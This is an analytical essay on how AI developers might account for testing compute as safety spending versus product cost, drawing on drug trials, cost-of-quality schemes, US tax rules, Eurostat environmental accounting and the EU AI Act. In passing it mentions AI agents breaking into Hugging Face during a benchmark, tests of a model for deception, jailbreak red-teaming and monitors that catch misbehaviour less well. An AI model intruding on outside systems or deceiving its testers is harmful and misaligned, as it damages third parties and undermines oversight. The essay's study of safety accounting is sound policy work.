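Schons defines the AI side much more narrowly. He estimates that at least 95 percent of the cost of deploying a model goes to training, which he compares to manufacturing. He relies on unnamed industry insiders and on ChatGPT's estimated cost of $100 million, which he says included only a trivial amount for safety measures. The safety share may well be that low, since ordinary evaluations probably take well under 1 percent of a large developer's R&D compute.

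But he doesn't count AI developers' efficacy tests, such as benchmarks of how well a model writes code or answers health questions. He also leaves out experiments and training runs that developers abandon because of poor results, even though he counts a drug that fails in trials as part of the cost of quality and safety.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI developer spends 2 percent of its R&D budget on safety tests, 3 percent on ability benchmarks and 30 percent on experiments and models it later drops. The developer's share would be 35 percent by the method Schons uses for drugs, but 2 percent by the method he uses for AI. Much of the contrast between the two industries could therefore come from the definitions.

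He asks fairly little of AI companies. He suggests a minimum ratio of "1:10 (training costs to assurance measures)", which read literally would mean spending ten times as much on assurance as on training. He must mean one tenth, because he then says his suggestion falls short of calls for a third of R&D budgets. A tenth is easier to defend than anything near 90 percent, and the case for it doesn't really depend on the drug comparison being exact.

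### Where the analogy fails

The law requires drug companies to run trials before they can sell a medicine, while most of the AI tests described so far depend largely on developers' own policies. The share of a drug company's spending that goes to trials, even if high, is therefore evidence of what regulators demand, but only weak evidence of how much the company cares about safety.

Testing also makes up a larger share of development costs for drugs than for large AI models. Drug companies in PhRMA's survey spent more than three times as much on phases 1 to 3 as on everything before human trials, including discovery. IFPMA's *Always Innovating* (2025), a report by the international drug industry association, also describes late-stage clinical development as often the most expensive phase of R&D. Because training a large AI model costs far more than testing it, an AI developer could test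 very thoroughly and still report a much smaller percentage spent on testing than a drug company.

Testing AI the way companies test drugs could change that. Schons calculates the cost of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than one in 1,000 well-funded groups could get dangerous help from a model. By the rule of three, about 3,000 groups would have to try and fail. At $1 million each, that comes to $3 billion, roughly 100 times his figure for a phase 3 trial and nearly three quarters of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on R&D compute in 2025. Much of that money would presumably pay for people's time rather than compute, and it would cover only one version of the model.

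A drug company that changes a medicine after phase 3 generally needs new studies to show that the old evidence still applies. AI developers, by contrast, routinely use test results to retrain a model, as OpenAI did with the attacks found by GPT-Red. This is closer to what the Frascati Manual calls testing a prototype, which counts as R&D until the necessary changes have been made and testing is satisfactorily complete. The case for calling such a test R&D is therefore at least as strong as it is for a phase 3 trial, but that doesn't make it safety spending.

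Drug trials and AI safety tests also differ in whose safety they protect. A drug trial mainly looks for harm to the person taking the drug, who is also the customer, so a safer medicine is a better product. Schons points out that drug companies don't design their trials to find out whether someone could use a medicine against other people. AI developers do test for that kind of harm when they check whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Drug companies can account for safety and quality together because patients want both, but a customer who buys a coding assistant gains little from a test that protects strangers.

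## How do manufacturers and software firms account for testing?

The accounting rules for drugs have no separate line for testing, but many manufacturers use a scheme that does, called cost of quality. It shows managers how much the firm spends on avoiding, finding and fixing defects. A firm can use it alongside the accounts it publishes for investors, so the same test may be a production cost in those accounts and a quality cost in the managers' report.

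The idea dates from the 1950s. Joseph Juran's *Quality-Control Handbook* (1951) described avoidable quality costs as "gold in the mine", according to a book excerpt from Simon & Schuster. Hewlett-Packard, like most American companies, was wasting 20 to 30 percent of its output because of poor quality, according to the same excerpt. In 1956 Armand Feigenbaum, who ran quality control at General Electric, divided quality costs into four categories. The American Society for Quality (ASQ) credits him with the first text to do so.

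### The four categories

The society's current reference page, ASQ's *Cost of Quality (COQ)*, still uses Feigenbaum's categories:

- Prevention costs are what a firm spends to stop defects from arising, for example by writing specifications and training staff.
- Appraisal costs are what it spends on measuring and checking, such as inspecting parts or auditing the quality system.
- Internal failure costs come from defects the firm finds before the customer receives the product. They include scrap, rework and finding out what went wrong.
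- External failure costs come from defects found after that, and include repairs, warranty claims and product recalls.

Suppose a factory sells $10 million of kettles a year. After a bad year for warranty claims, it trains its assembly workers better and tests more of its kettles.

| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Appraisal | $60,000 | $90,000 |
| Internal failure | $100,000 | $110,000 |
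| External failure | $200,000 | $80,000 |
| Total | $400,000 | $340,000 |

The factory spends $50,000 more on prevention and appraisal, but its total quality costs fall by $60,000. Internal failure costs rise because the extra tests catch faulty kettles that customers would otherwise have sent back. Appraisal rises from 15 to 26 percent of quality costs, but its share would have risen to 19 percent even if testing had stayed at $60,000 and the other costs had matched the second column.

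Quality Magazine defines cost of quality as any cost a firm wouldn't have if quality were perfect, so even a useful test counts as something the firm would rather not need. A factory manager therefore wants the total to fall, whereas readers of an AI developer's safety share usually treat a higher number as better. A developer could use the same cost categories without aiming to lower the total, but it would have to say so.

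### The same categories at an AI developer

Most AI safety work has a fairly natural place in the scheme.

| Category | Work at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Prevention | Alignment research, and training a model to refuse harmful requests |
| Appraisal | Evaluations and red-teaming, including the compute for grading |
| Internal failure | Retraining a model that failed a test |
| External failure | Investigating and fixing incidents after release |

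Red-teaming is harder to classify when its results become training data. Before the release of GPT-5.6, the UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks and OpenAI worked to block them. Finding a jailbreak is an appraisal cost, and fixing the model is an internal failure cost. Using the same attack to train the developer's next model would be a prevention cost, and keeping it as a regression test would be another appraisal cost.

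A developer can still tell whether most of its compute is appraisal. Say it uses 100,000 chip-hours to search for attacks, 300,000 to retrain the model on the successful ones and 50,000 to test the result. The search is appraisal. The retraining is internal failure if it repairs a model that failed, or prevention if the developer had always planned it. The repeat tests could count as appraisal or as part of the repair, so appraisal is between 22 and 33 percent of the compute, which is a tolerable uncertainty.

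GPT-Red is harder to classify because OpenAI trained it alongside the models defending against it. ASQ says that firms plan prevention costs and incur them "before actual operation". OpenAI trained GPT-Red to make its models more robust, so most of that compute seems to fit prevention better than appraisal. The later runs that measured how often GPT-Red could beat the finished models are appraisal. Because training an attacker can cost far more than running tests, counting the training as prevention would probably leave very little spending under appraisal.

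The scheme also classes failures as internal before the customer receives the product and external afterward. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while working on a benchmark. Since no sale was involved, the break-in looks like an internal failure under this rule, but the label fits poorly because the harm reached an outside company.

A dangerous ability is not necessarily a defect. ASQ describes appraisal as checking that things "conform to specifications". A leaking kettle is defective, but a model that does well on virology questions may be what a vaccine researcher wants. A developer can specify that the model must not help an attacker, and test against that. The test then counts as appraisal because the developer chose to protect strangers, whether or not any customer asked for it.

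External failure has a similar gap because it counts only the firm's own costs. If a kettle burns down the flat next door, the damage is included only to the extent that the manufacturer pays for it. A developer that decided how much to test by what it saved on external failure would therefore test too little for harms to other people.

### Quality control or design testing?

US tax rules divide appraisal further by letting firms treat some tests as research. The Treasury regulation under Section 174 of the tax code, which covers research costs, excludes "ordinary testing or inspection of materials or products for quality control". The regulation's text, in Tax Notes' *Sec. 1.174-2 Definition of research and experimental expenditures*, defines quality-control testing as checking whether particular units meet specified parameters. The exclusion does not cover testing whether the design is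 appropriate.

In 1994, the Treasury clarified whether research includes validation testing, which checks that a design does what the firm intended. Several people who commented on the draft had asked for confirmation that it does, according to the Federal Register (1994), where US agencies publish their rules.

In one of the regulation's examples, a company builds a custom machine unlike any it has designed before. The $10,000 it spends on a trial model and the $1,000 it spends testing whether the features the customer wants will work together count as research, but the $20,000 it spends making the customer's machine does not. A component then fails a quality-control test because of its design. The company spends $8,000 redesigning and retesting the component, which is research, and $2,000 making the new one, which isn't. Cost-of-quality accounting would class the $8,000 as an internal failure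 cost, so a firm can report the same work to its managers as a failure cost and to the tax authority as research.

The research credit, under section 41, directly reduces a firm's tax bill and has stricter conditions. eCFR's *§ 1.41-4 Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years*, in the government's online federal regulations, sets them out. The cost must qualify as research under section 174. At least 80 percent of the research activities on a product must also be part of a process of experimentation, in which the firm evaluates alternatives because it doesn't yet know what will work. Routine quality-control testing doesn't qualify. For example, a manufacturer that checks whether its new paint nozzles work as specified is doing quality control, because the nozzles' maker had already worked out how to do the job.

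Tests of a new AI model would mostly be design tests. OpenAI needed to know whether Astra, with its safeguards, was fit to release, not whether one copy matched an approved original. Trying out several safeguards and retraining the model looks like experimentation. A virology test on its own doesn't compare alternatives, but it might still qualify as part of the other 20 percent if no exclusion applied.

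The credit may exclude some pre-release testing, because it doesn't cover work on a product that is ready for sale or that meets the firm's own basic requirements for selling it. Suppose a model writes good code and is waiting only for the results of a biology test. If the developer's rules forbid a release until the model passes, the developer can argue that it isn't ready. Without such a rule, that argument is much weaker. The regulation has a separate exception for drug companies, whose trials before US commercial production can qualify even when the drug is on sale abroad.

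Tests of minor updates are harder to classify. Retraining changes the model itself, and an update meant to improve its coding might also weaken its refusals, so the developer is testing a changed design even if it reuses last year's questions. Regression tests resemble quality control in that their questions and passing score are already set, but a factory runs such tests to find differences between units of one design, and copies of a model are normally identical.

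In a comparable example in the section 174 regulation, an aircraft manufacturer lengthens a fuselage by 40 feet. The longer version counts as a new product because what the company learned from the old one doesn't resolve the uncertainty about the new design. For smaller changes, a firm may have to look only at the uncertain component.

There is also specific guidance for software. The IRS's *Guidance on Amortization of Specified Research or Experimental Expenditures under Section 174* (2023), from the US tax authority, treats testing as development until the software is ready for sale or, if the firm made it for its own use, in service. After that, firms can still count work on upgrades that add functions or make the software materially faster or more efficient. They can't count maintenance, such as fixing programming errors. Assuming that an AI model counts as software, the rules would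 probably give these results:

| Test | Probable tax treatment |
|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests on a new model | Design testing, so research |
| Comparing several fixes after a failed test, before release | Research, and probably eligible for the credit |
| Regression tests on an update that adds an ability | Development of an upgrade |
| Checking a small repair to a released model | Maintenance |
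| Checking that each server gives the same answers as the approved model | Quality control |

These classifications don't depend on how much a test matters for safety. A patch that stops a released model from helping with cyberattacks may add no functions, so it could count as maintenance, while an update that made the same model better at attacking software would count as development.

Tax changes have also affected which label firms have reason to use. For tax years beginning in 2022 to 2024, firms had to deduct the cost of domestic research over five years, which gave them some reason to call a test quality control and deduct it sooner. The IRS's *Bulletin No. 2025–38* (2025) explains that a new law lets firms deduct domestic research at once for tax years beginning after 2024 and treats all software development as research. Research done abroad must still be deducted over 15 years. A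 developer that now classifies more of its American testing as research may simply be responding to the tax rules.

### Dividing a shared cost

The tax rules are more helpful for dividing costs, which developers would need to do if they reported appraisal separately. The IRS's 2023 guidance lets firms divide shared costs by any measure reasonably connected to the work, as long as they use it consistently. In its example, engineers spend 20 percent of their time on research, so 20 percent of their $200,000 in wages counts as research spending. A developer could similarly divide the cost of a shared cluster by chip-hours.

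Another example in the section 174 regulation suggests how to divide the cost of training GPT-Red, which doesn't clearly belong to any one of the models it tests. An aircraft manufacturer builds a test bed for $5 million. The yearly depreciation, rather than the building cost, counts as research spending on its aircraft, to the extent that the firm uses the test bed for that research. Similarly, if an attacker cost $40 million to train, the made-up figure used earlier, and a developer used it equally on four releases, $10 million would be assigned to each release.

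Neither method can divide a single run that serves two purposes. The research credit has a rule for a similar problem with software that supports both a firm's own administration and its dealings with outsiders. Once the firm has separated whatever it can, it may count 25 percent of the qualifying cost of the rest, provided that outside use is expected to be at least 10 percent of the total. The 25 percent is a convention and doesn't measure anything, but it shows that regulators will accept a rough number to avoid arguing over each case.

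### Testing in software firms' accounts

In the accounts that firms publish for investors, the treatment of software depends partly on how customers get it. *Accounting for Internal-Use Software Under ASU 2025-06*, by the accounting firm Crowe, explains that software customers pay to use over the internet is often "internal-use software" because they can't take a copy or can't practically run one themselves. Most commercial AI models seem to fit this description. Models that developers license for customers to run on their own machines generally come under separate rules for software sold to customers.

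The older internal-use rules divide a project into stages. Firms expense the early planning and the work after launch, and capitalise most of the coding and testing in between. A bank that spends $2 million testing a new payroll system would therefore record that sum as part of the system's cost.

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets US accounting rules, has removed the stages from this approach and clarified when firms start to capitalise costs, according to EY (2025). The new rules apply to financial years beginning after 15 December 2027, though firms may adopt them early, according to KPMG's *FASB issues final ASU on software cost accounting* (2026).

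Under the update, a firm cannot capitalise software costs while there is significant uncertainty about whether the software can be developed. Crowe's *FASB Revises Internal-Use Software Cost Guidance* notes that when novel or unproven features cause the uncertainty, coding and testing may be the only way to remove it. FASB expects firms to capitalise less of the cost of software delivered through the cloud as a result.

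A developer of a large new model would probably expense nearly all its pre-release testing under these rules, because little is left to build once the tests have removed the uncertainty. It might capitalise a routine update to a well-understood feature, including the testing. The rules for software sold to customers give a roughly similar result, since firms expense development as R&D until they have shown that the product is technologically feasible. FASB left those rules unchanged, according to KPMG.

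Investors can't tell from either set of accounts how much a firm spent on testing, because the cost is combined with others in R&D expense or in the value of the software. KPMG reports that FASB decided not to require even an annual table of changes in firms' capitalised software costs.

### Crash tests and people outside the car

Car crash tests are probably the closest manufacturing parallel to a dangerous-capability evaluation. They are a form of design testing, in which engineers crash a prototype that will never be sold to learn whether the design protects people. Once production starts, workers check the welds on the cars that customers will drive, which also concerns safety but is quality control.

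Under the section 174 regulation, the cost of a product can count as research even if testing destroys it. In one example, a manufacturer spends $5,000 on several models of a new product and exposes them to heat, cold, water and vibration until most of them stop working. The whole $5,000 is research, including the cost of one model that the firm later sells. A tested AI system is usually like the model that was sold, because the developer goes on to release it.

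A legal requirement to do the work doesn't change the answer either. The research-credit regulation describes a carmaker that lowers a car's hood to meet government fuel-economy rules and has to rework the airflow and cooling. Experimentation makes up 85 percent of the work, which meets the credit's 80 percent minimum. A carmaker that redesigned a car to pass a mandatory crash test could presumably claim the credit on the same grounds.

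Carmakers also have commercial reasons to do well in crash tests. Public bodies and insurers publish safety ratings, and manufacturers advertise good ones. Most people would still call a crash test a safety test, because it measures injuries. So a test can be both safety work and an ordinary cost of selling the product, and an AI evaluation can be safety work even if the developer profits from it.

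This is easiest to accept when the test protects the buyer. Euro NCAP, the European car-rating programme, also fires dummy heads and legs at the front of a car to estimate how badly it would injure a pedestrian. The driver gains little from a softer hood, but the tax rules would treat engineering work for the driver and for the pedestrian the same way, since both resolve uncertainty about a design.

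Cost of quality wouldn't separate out the pedestrian tests either, unless the manufacturer chose to. The manufacturer could do so easily, because those tests use their own equipment and produce their own results. ANSI, the American standards institute, says ASQ's current technical report on the method, TR2:2024, applies whether or not a firm has a formal management system for quality, the environment or workplace safety. A firm that wanted to track what it spends on protecting outsiders could therefore add a line for it.

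These precedents show that an AI developer can report appraisal as its own category, with the compute for prevention and retraining on separate lines. Readers who consider testing to be safety work could add the appraisal line to the safety share, and others could leave it out. The figures might be rough at first. In a 2025 survey that ASQ cites, only 31 percent of respondents felt they fully understood how quality costs affect their organisation's finances, even though manufacturers have had these categories for about seventy years.

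Tax and accounting rules classify testing by whether a design is uncertain or a product is ready to sell. A biology evaluation can meet those conditions as easily as a test of how well a model writes code, so the rules don't determine whether testing for hazards to outsiders is safety spending.

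## Which criterion decides whether a testing run is safety work or a product cost?

Tax and accounting rules leave this question open, so answering it requires another criterion. Six are plausible: the run's main purpose, whether the developer would have done it anyway, who would bear the harm being tested for, whether the result can stop a release, whether the findings stay useful after the model is no longer in use, and whether a law or contract requires the run.

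Government statisticians have worked on the first two since the 1990s, because they measure what companies spend on protecting the environment. A factory may buy a machine that pollutes less and also makes more paint, and someone has to decide how much of the price counts as environmental spending.

### Main purpose

Under the main-purpose rule, a cost counts entirely toward the category that was its main purpose. The rule suits developers who want credit for their testing, and OpenAI relied on it when it described GPT-Red's compute as purely for safety. It also fits ordinary speech, in which a smoke alarm is safety equipment even if a shopkeeper buys it only to get insurance.

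Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, applies the rule to whole economies. Its handbook for national statistics offices, *Environmental protection expenditure accounts* (2017), defines environmental protection as activities whose main purpose is to prevent, reduce or eliminate pollution and other damage to the environment. Buses and trains reduce pollution when people use them instead of cars, but the handbook excludes public transport because statisticians can't easily separate its environmental purpose from aims such as road safety and better living conditions.

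The obvious objection to judging spending by its purpose is that a company can claim any purpose it likes. In *Definitions of environmental protection expenditure variables used for industry data collection*, a discussion paper for a Eurostat task force, Johansson (2001) conceded that only the company knows what an investment was for. He added that, idealism aside, a company does everything either to make money or because it has to. Taken literally, that would mean no company ever spends anything on the environment, and no AI developer ever spends anything on safety.

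His solution was to look at what the equipment directly does, so a filter counts even if a firm fits it to impress its neighbours. The task force adopted this approach in Eurostat's *Definitions and guidelines for measurement and reporting of company environmental protection expenditure* (2001). If the primary function of a measure is environmental protection, its cost counts, whether the company acted because of the law, its customers, its market share or its image.

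The 2017 handbook lists six ways to interpret "purpose": the real intention, the aim written into legislation, the stated intention, the technical nature of the activity, its presumed effect and its proven effect. Eurostat mainly uses technical nature, which it considers the most neutral. A statistician can check whether an activity is suited to reducing pollution without knowing why anyone does it. Even so, the handbook describes the purpose criterion as partly subjective and notes that its results may change over time and differ between countries.

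This approach works well for many AI tests. When a developer gives virology questions to a helpful-only copy of the model, which no customer will use, the run is suited to finding a biological hazard and very little else, so we can classify it without knowing the developer's motives. Tests that find nothing also count as safety work, since Johansson includes spending that has an environmental purpose but no proven effect. Apollo Research's tests of Astra for deception would therefore be safety work, even though Apollo didn't think the low rate of deception it found proved much.

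The technical nature of the work is much less useful for classifying a benchmark such as the machine-learning competitions, where the safety team and the sales team want the same result. To split such costs, the statisticians added a comparison with what the company would otherwise have done.

### What would the developer have done anyway?

The counterfactual criterion counts only work a firm would not have done for commercial reasons. It appeals to people who suspect developers inflate their safety figures. If a safety share is meant to show outsiders how much a developer gives up for safety, it should exclude tests the developer would have paid for anyway.

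The 2001 guidelines contain a version of this criterion. Eurostat excludes actions that help the environment if the company would have taken them regardless of environmental considerations. For equipment, the guidelines and Johansson's paper lead to roughly this procedure:

1. If the equipment only treats pollution, like a filter on a chimney, count the full cost. Statisticians call this "end-of-pipe" equipment.
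2. If one part of a machine protects the environment, like the catalytic converter in a car, count that part.
3. If the cleaner feature is built into the whole machine, count the extra cost compared with the cheapest machine that does the same job without it.
4. If nobody can estimate the extra cost, count everything when the main function is environmental and nothing when it isn't.

Suppose a paint factory buys a low-emission mixer for $1.2 million, when the cheapest comparable mixer costs $1 million. It reports the $200,000 difference as environmental spending. If no cheaper, dirtier mixer is available, it reports none.

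Johansson describes several messier cases from Swedish surveys. The authorities told a wood company to reduce its emissions to water, which came largely from sprinkling stored timber. The company bought equipment that used less water, which also saved it a little money, and the statisticians counted the full cost. A mining and steel company that had to cut its sulphur emissions could have fitted a filter and sent the waste to landfill, but it built a plant that turned the sulphur into sulphuric acid. The company considered the whole plant an environmental investment, because the acid was worth so little that in some years it had to pay someone to take it.

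In another case, manufacturers that adapted their furnaces to burn renewable fuel could usually count the cost, but energy producers could not count the same kind of investment, because producing energy was their main business. AI developers could face the same problem. A developer that sells security software would probably run cyberattack benchmarks to improve its product, while one that sells a writing assistant would have little commercial reason to. Under the counterfactual criterion, identical runs would be a product cost at the first company and safety work at the second.

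Counting only the extra cost as safety spending is still the best available method for a dual-purpose run. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sales team would settle for running the machine-learning benchmark three times at normal settings, for $20,000. The safety team wants ten attempts with a much higher token limit, for $80,000, and the sales team can use those results too. The extra cost is $60,000, so three quarters of the run's cost counts as safety work. The developer only has to document what a plausible commercial version would have cost.

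The answer depends heavily on the baseline, though. Johansson asked whether to compare equipment with the most polluting version in existence, the most common or the cheapest, and some companies told the statisticians that their plants were too specialised for any standard comparison. If the baseline is standard equipment, filters always count but cleaner machines stop counting once everyone has them, a result he called "rather paradoxical". Thorough AI testing would similarly stop counting as safety spending once rivals copied it. The guidelines use the cheapest available alternative as the baseline, which causes fewer problems for AI testing because a developer can nearly always run fewer tests.

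Under the 2001 guidelines, a measure can count even if a company took it to please customers, so the statisticians' counterfactual is a world in which nobody cares about pollution. The sceptic about AI safety spending uses a different counterfactual, in which the developer cares only about money but customers still care about safety. Tests for prompt injection count as safety spending under the first, because nobody would run them without any concern about stolen data, but not under the second, because customers would demand them.

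The sceptic's version is closer to what people want to know about a developer's motives, but it is hard to apply. The Eurostat task force considered a similar rule that would exclude profitable measures. Johansson warned that companies find revenues harder to estimate than spending, that profits depend on volatile prices, and that extra sales from a better image are especially hard to measure. An AI developer would have at least as much trouble working out what its reputation for safety is worth.

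### Who would bear the harm?

Another way to classify the runs is by who would get hurt if nobody ran them. Testing for harm to customers would then be a product cost, and testing for harm to anyone else would be safety work.

The best case for counting testing as safety work comes from METR, which argues that powerful models aren't ordinary products, because they can endanger the public before anyone buys them. Economists call harms to people outside a transaction externalities. If customers won't pay for tests that protect strangers, it seems reasonable to credit the developer for running them.

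METR mainly concludes that a test tied to public release comes too late for harms that begin during training or internal use. Theft is especially hard to undo. A company can end the risk from malicious customers by taking a model off sale, but thieves can steal a trained model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) even if nobody uses them again. METR points out that society requires strong security for dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology long before anyone deploys them. It wants developers to forecast a model's capabilities and avoid building models that their safeguards can't handle.

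METR's argument is about risk management, but it also affects accounting. A developer that counts only "pre-deployment evaluations" as safety work would leave out some tests it runs before or during internal use. Those tests are the hardest to justify as product costs, since there may not be a product yet. METR still thinks tests before release are probably necessary and can prevent harms such as criminals using a model for cybercrime.

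Environmental statistics also classify protective measures by where the harm would occur. Eurostat excludes measures that protect a factory's own workers from pollution and noise, but it includes measures that keep the same pollutants from harming the environment outside.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) makes a similar distinction for AI compute. Some laws apply only to models whose development used more than a set amount of compute, so developers may want to report less. The paper suggests seven principles for counting it. The first is to count everything a developer spends on a project, including work that did not directly contribute to the final model. The paper cites DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million but left out the cost of training R1, another model that had helped teach it.

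Casper and colleagues include testing in their definition of development, so if a developer trains a model, evaluates it, retrains it and evaluates it again, all of that compute counts. But they would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, as long as it doesn't also make the model more capable. Their examples are filtering child sexual abuse material out of training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests and testing for national security risks. A developer could therefore exempt the virology test but would have to count a coding benchmark. The machine-learning benchmark would probably count too, if its results helped the developer improve the model.

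GPT-Red is a difficult case under this proposal. OpenAI found that training against it did not affect the product's ordinary abilities, which favours an exemption. But prompt injection mainly threatens the customers who use AI agents, and protecting customers may not count as reducing risks to society. The proposal's word "only" is also a stricter requirement than "mainly" would be.

Casper and colleagues want the exemption so that compute limits don't discourage safety work. That is a good reason, but the exemption also gives developers another motive to label work as safety. Suppose a law applies above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a developer has used 1.02 × 10<sup>26</sup>, including 0.03 × 10<sup>26</sup> on tests and on training an attacker. Exempting all of that would bring its total down to 0.99 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and the law would no longer apply. The same label would also raise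 its safety share. Casper and colleagues recognise the danger of "safetywashing" (passing off other work as safety work) and would require an auditable justification for each exemption.

The harm criterion has two problems as a way to classify tests. The first is that a single failure can hurt several people. If an attacker hijacks a company's email agent, the stolen files may contain other people's medical records. When a hospital buys a model that gives bad health advice, the patient suffers rather than the customer. A developer could record harm to customers and to other people separately, much as Euro NCAP reports separately on drivers and pedestrians.

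The more serious problem is that protecting customers is also safety work. By this criterion, a seat belt would be an ordinary product feature. The criterion therefore distinguishes two kinds of safety spending well, but is much worse at telling safety spending from other spending.

### Can the result stop a release?

A developer with a written release policy might say that any test that could stop a launch is safety work. This view has some merit, because a company that agrees to delay a model over a bad score is risking far more money than the test costs, while a company that only puts the score in a chart risks nothing.

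But a testing run isn't safety work just because it serves as a release gate. Suppose a developer refuses to launch a new model until it writes better code than the old one. The coding benchmark is then a release gate, and a bad result could delay the launch for months, but the benchmark has nothing to do with safety. Drug factories likewise hold back batches that fail routine quality control.

Counting only gates concerned with serious harm would give sensible answers, but only because the type of harm would then decide each case. Once people know that a test checks whether a model can help with biological weapons, they can call it a safety test without knowing whether it can stop a launch.

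A test can also be safety work without determining whether a model is released. OpenAI's monitors were worse at detecting misbehaviour from Astra's written reasoning than from its predecessor's, and OpenAI released Astra anyway. It would be odd to call that measurement a product cost because the release went ahead.

The criterion also makes the answer depend on company policy. A developer could turn a $40,000 virology run from a product cost into safety work by adding a sentence to its rules. It could also set a threshold too high for any model to reach. Gates are better used as evidence of how seriously a developer takes its results. If two developers run the same tests and only one has promised to act on the results, outsiders should want to know that, but both developers are using the same kind of compute.

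### Does the knowledge outlast the model?

Describing testing as an investment in safety makes sense only if the testing produces something that lasts, and some of it clearly does. A better method for catching deception could be useful on many later models, while a regression test on one checkpoint may be useless as soon as engineers save the next one.

Casper and colleagues raise a related difficulty. If a company does basic research and later uses the results to build a model, it isn't clear whether the research was part of that model's development. They expect some ambiguity to remain under any rules.

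Lasting knowledge doesn't distinguish safety from commerce, even where it is clear whether a run produces it. A developer that learns how to train better coding models can also use that knowledge for years. The criterion would also exclude routine checks that protect people, whereas environmental statisticians count such checks. The classification in the 2001 guidelines has a line called "measurement, control, laboratories and the like" for each of seven environmental areas, including air, wastewater and noise. Measuring exhaust gases counts as environmental protection even though each reading is soon out of date. Eurostat puts research and development in a separate class, so measurement and research both count, but readers can tell them apart.

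The guidelines exclude weather stations from the line for air. A weather station measures the air, but it isn't there to detect pollution. Similarly, a coding benchmark measures a model but isn't meant to detect hazards.

How long test results stay useful can show that a run was an investment, but not that it was an investment in safety. A defender of the investment view could say that a series of scores stays useful after the individual scores go out of date. Comparing one model with the next shows how fast a dangerous ability is growing, which should help with the forecasting that METR wants and is a good reason to repeat the same tests. But a series of coding scores stays useful for just as long.

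### Does a law or contract require the test?

If the law requires a test, a sceptic may see its cost as something like a licence fee. Every company that wants to sell the product has to pay it, so paying it is weak evidence of how much a company cares about safety.

The EU now has such a law. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Providers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice for general-purpose AI or in some other way, but they must evaluate their models whether or not they sign.

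ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists four kinds of risk that need particular attention under the code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; offensive cyber abilities; and harmful manipulation. The law firm BCLP explains that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's systemic risks before putting it on the market. But the duties aren't confined to release. The safety chapter itself, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), describes model evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle", which partly addresses METR's complaint.

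The code also affects how much compute the tests use. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains that signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods to bring out what a model can do. These methods must match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and guard against the model deceiving its testers. Examples include adjusting the compute a model uses during a test, giving it tools, and fine-tuning it, which are some of the main things that make an evaluation expensive. METR's (2025) template for companies writing a safety framework under the code has a section on "adequate model evaluation resources".

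On the sceptic's view, then, the EU has turned many tests for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks into product costs, at least for models sold in Europe. This has some strange results. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before 2 August 2025 comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, so the same run on an older model could be safety work in 2026 and a product cost after the deadline. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, says that signatories need independent outside evaluators unless, for example, they can show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. An outside test could therefore change category because the developer had released a similar model the year before.

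Worse, if more countries made safety tests compulsory, every developer's safety share would fall, even if they all tested more.

Environmental statisticians don't have this problem because they count spending whether or not the law requires it. They sometimes single out the required part. An international manual excerpted in Johansson's paper describes a "compliance criterion", which covers the subset of environmental protection spending that companies undertake to comply with laws, conventions or voluntary agreements.

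The sceptic might answer that these statistics measure what a whole economy spends, while people use a safety share to judge one company's willingness to spend. That distinction is reasonable, and it suggests reporting how much testing goes beyond the legal minimum. But the EU minimum is hard to determine because signatories have to meet the state of the art. A developer that invents a more thorough test may therefore raise the minimum for everyone, including itself.

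Tests required by contract should be treated differently from tests required by law. If a bank won't buy an AI agent until the developer has tested it for prompt injection, a paying customer wants the test, which is decent evidence that it is a commercial cost. A public-safety law usually suggests that customers wouldn't pay for enough testing on their own, so a legal duty to look for biological weapons risks is, if anything, evidence that the test is for safety.

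### The criteria applied to the six kinds of run

The table applies each criterion in the form its supporters would use. Purpose means what the test is technically suited to find. "Done anyway" means that a developer that cares only about money, but has customers who care about safety, would still run the test. The gate column follows OpenAI's published rules for Astra. In the last column, a legal or contractual duty makes a run a product cost, on the sceptic's view. Without such a duty, the criterion can't be used to classify the run, since the absence of a law doesn't make a coding benchmark safety work.

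| Kind of run | Main purpose | Done anyway | Who bears the harm | Release gate | Lasting knowledge | Law or contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) General ability benchmarks | Product | Product | Product | Product | Product | No answer |
| (b) Regression tests | Split | Split | Split | Split | Product | Split |
| (c) Dangerous-capability evaluations | Safety | Mostly safety | Safety | Safety | Product | Product |
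| (d) Tests for misaligned behaviour | Safety | Split | Split | Split | Split | Product |
| (e) Red-teaming against data theft | Safety | Product | Mostly product | Product | Split | Product if a contract requires it |
| (f) Training an automated attacker | Safety | Product | Mostly product | Product | Safety | No answer |

General benchmarks are the only tests for which all the criteria that give an answer give the same one. Even among these, a health benchmark is a slightly awkward case, because the patient may not be the customer.

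Four criteria support classifying dangerous-capability evaluations as safety work, with a partial exception for tests such as the machine-learning benchmark, which a developer might run for commercial reasons. Two others, lasting knowledge and legal duty, count against this classification, but neither separates safety from commerce well. The case for treating these evaluations as safety work is therefore strong, though no single criterion settles it.

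Many of the split answers arise because one category contains several different tests. OpenAI's regression tests for Astra covered both harmful requests and factual errors, and a developer could easily log the two separately. Tests for misaligned behaviour also cover different kinds of harm. A model that attacks outside computers endangers strangers, while one that falsifies data mostly harms the customer who asked for the work.

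Testing runs involving data theft and automated attackers are safety work by purpose, because they are meant to find harm. But customers also want them badly enough that a purely commercial developer would probably pay for them. Better records wouldn't settle how to classify these runs, because people could agree on every fact about GPT-Red and still disagree about whether protecting paying customers belongs in a safety share.

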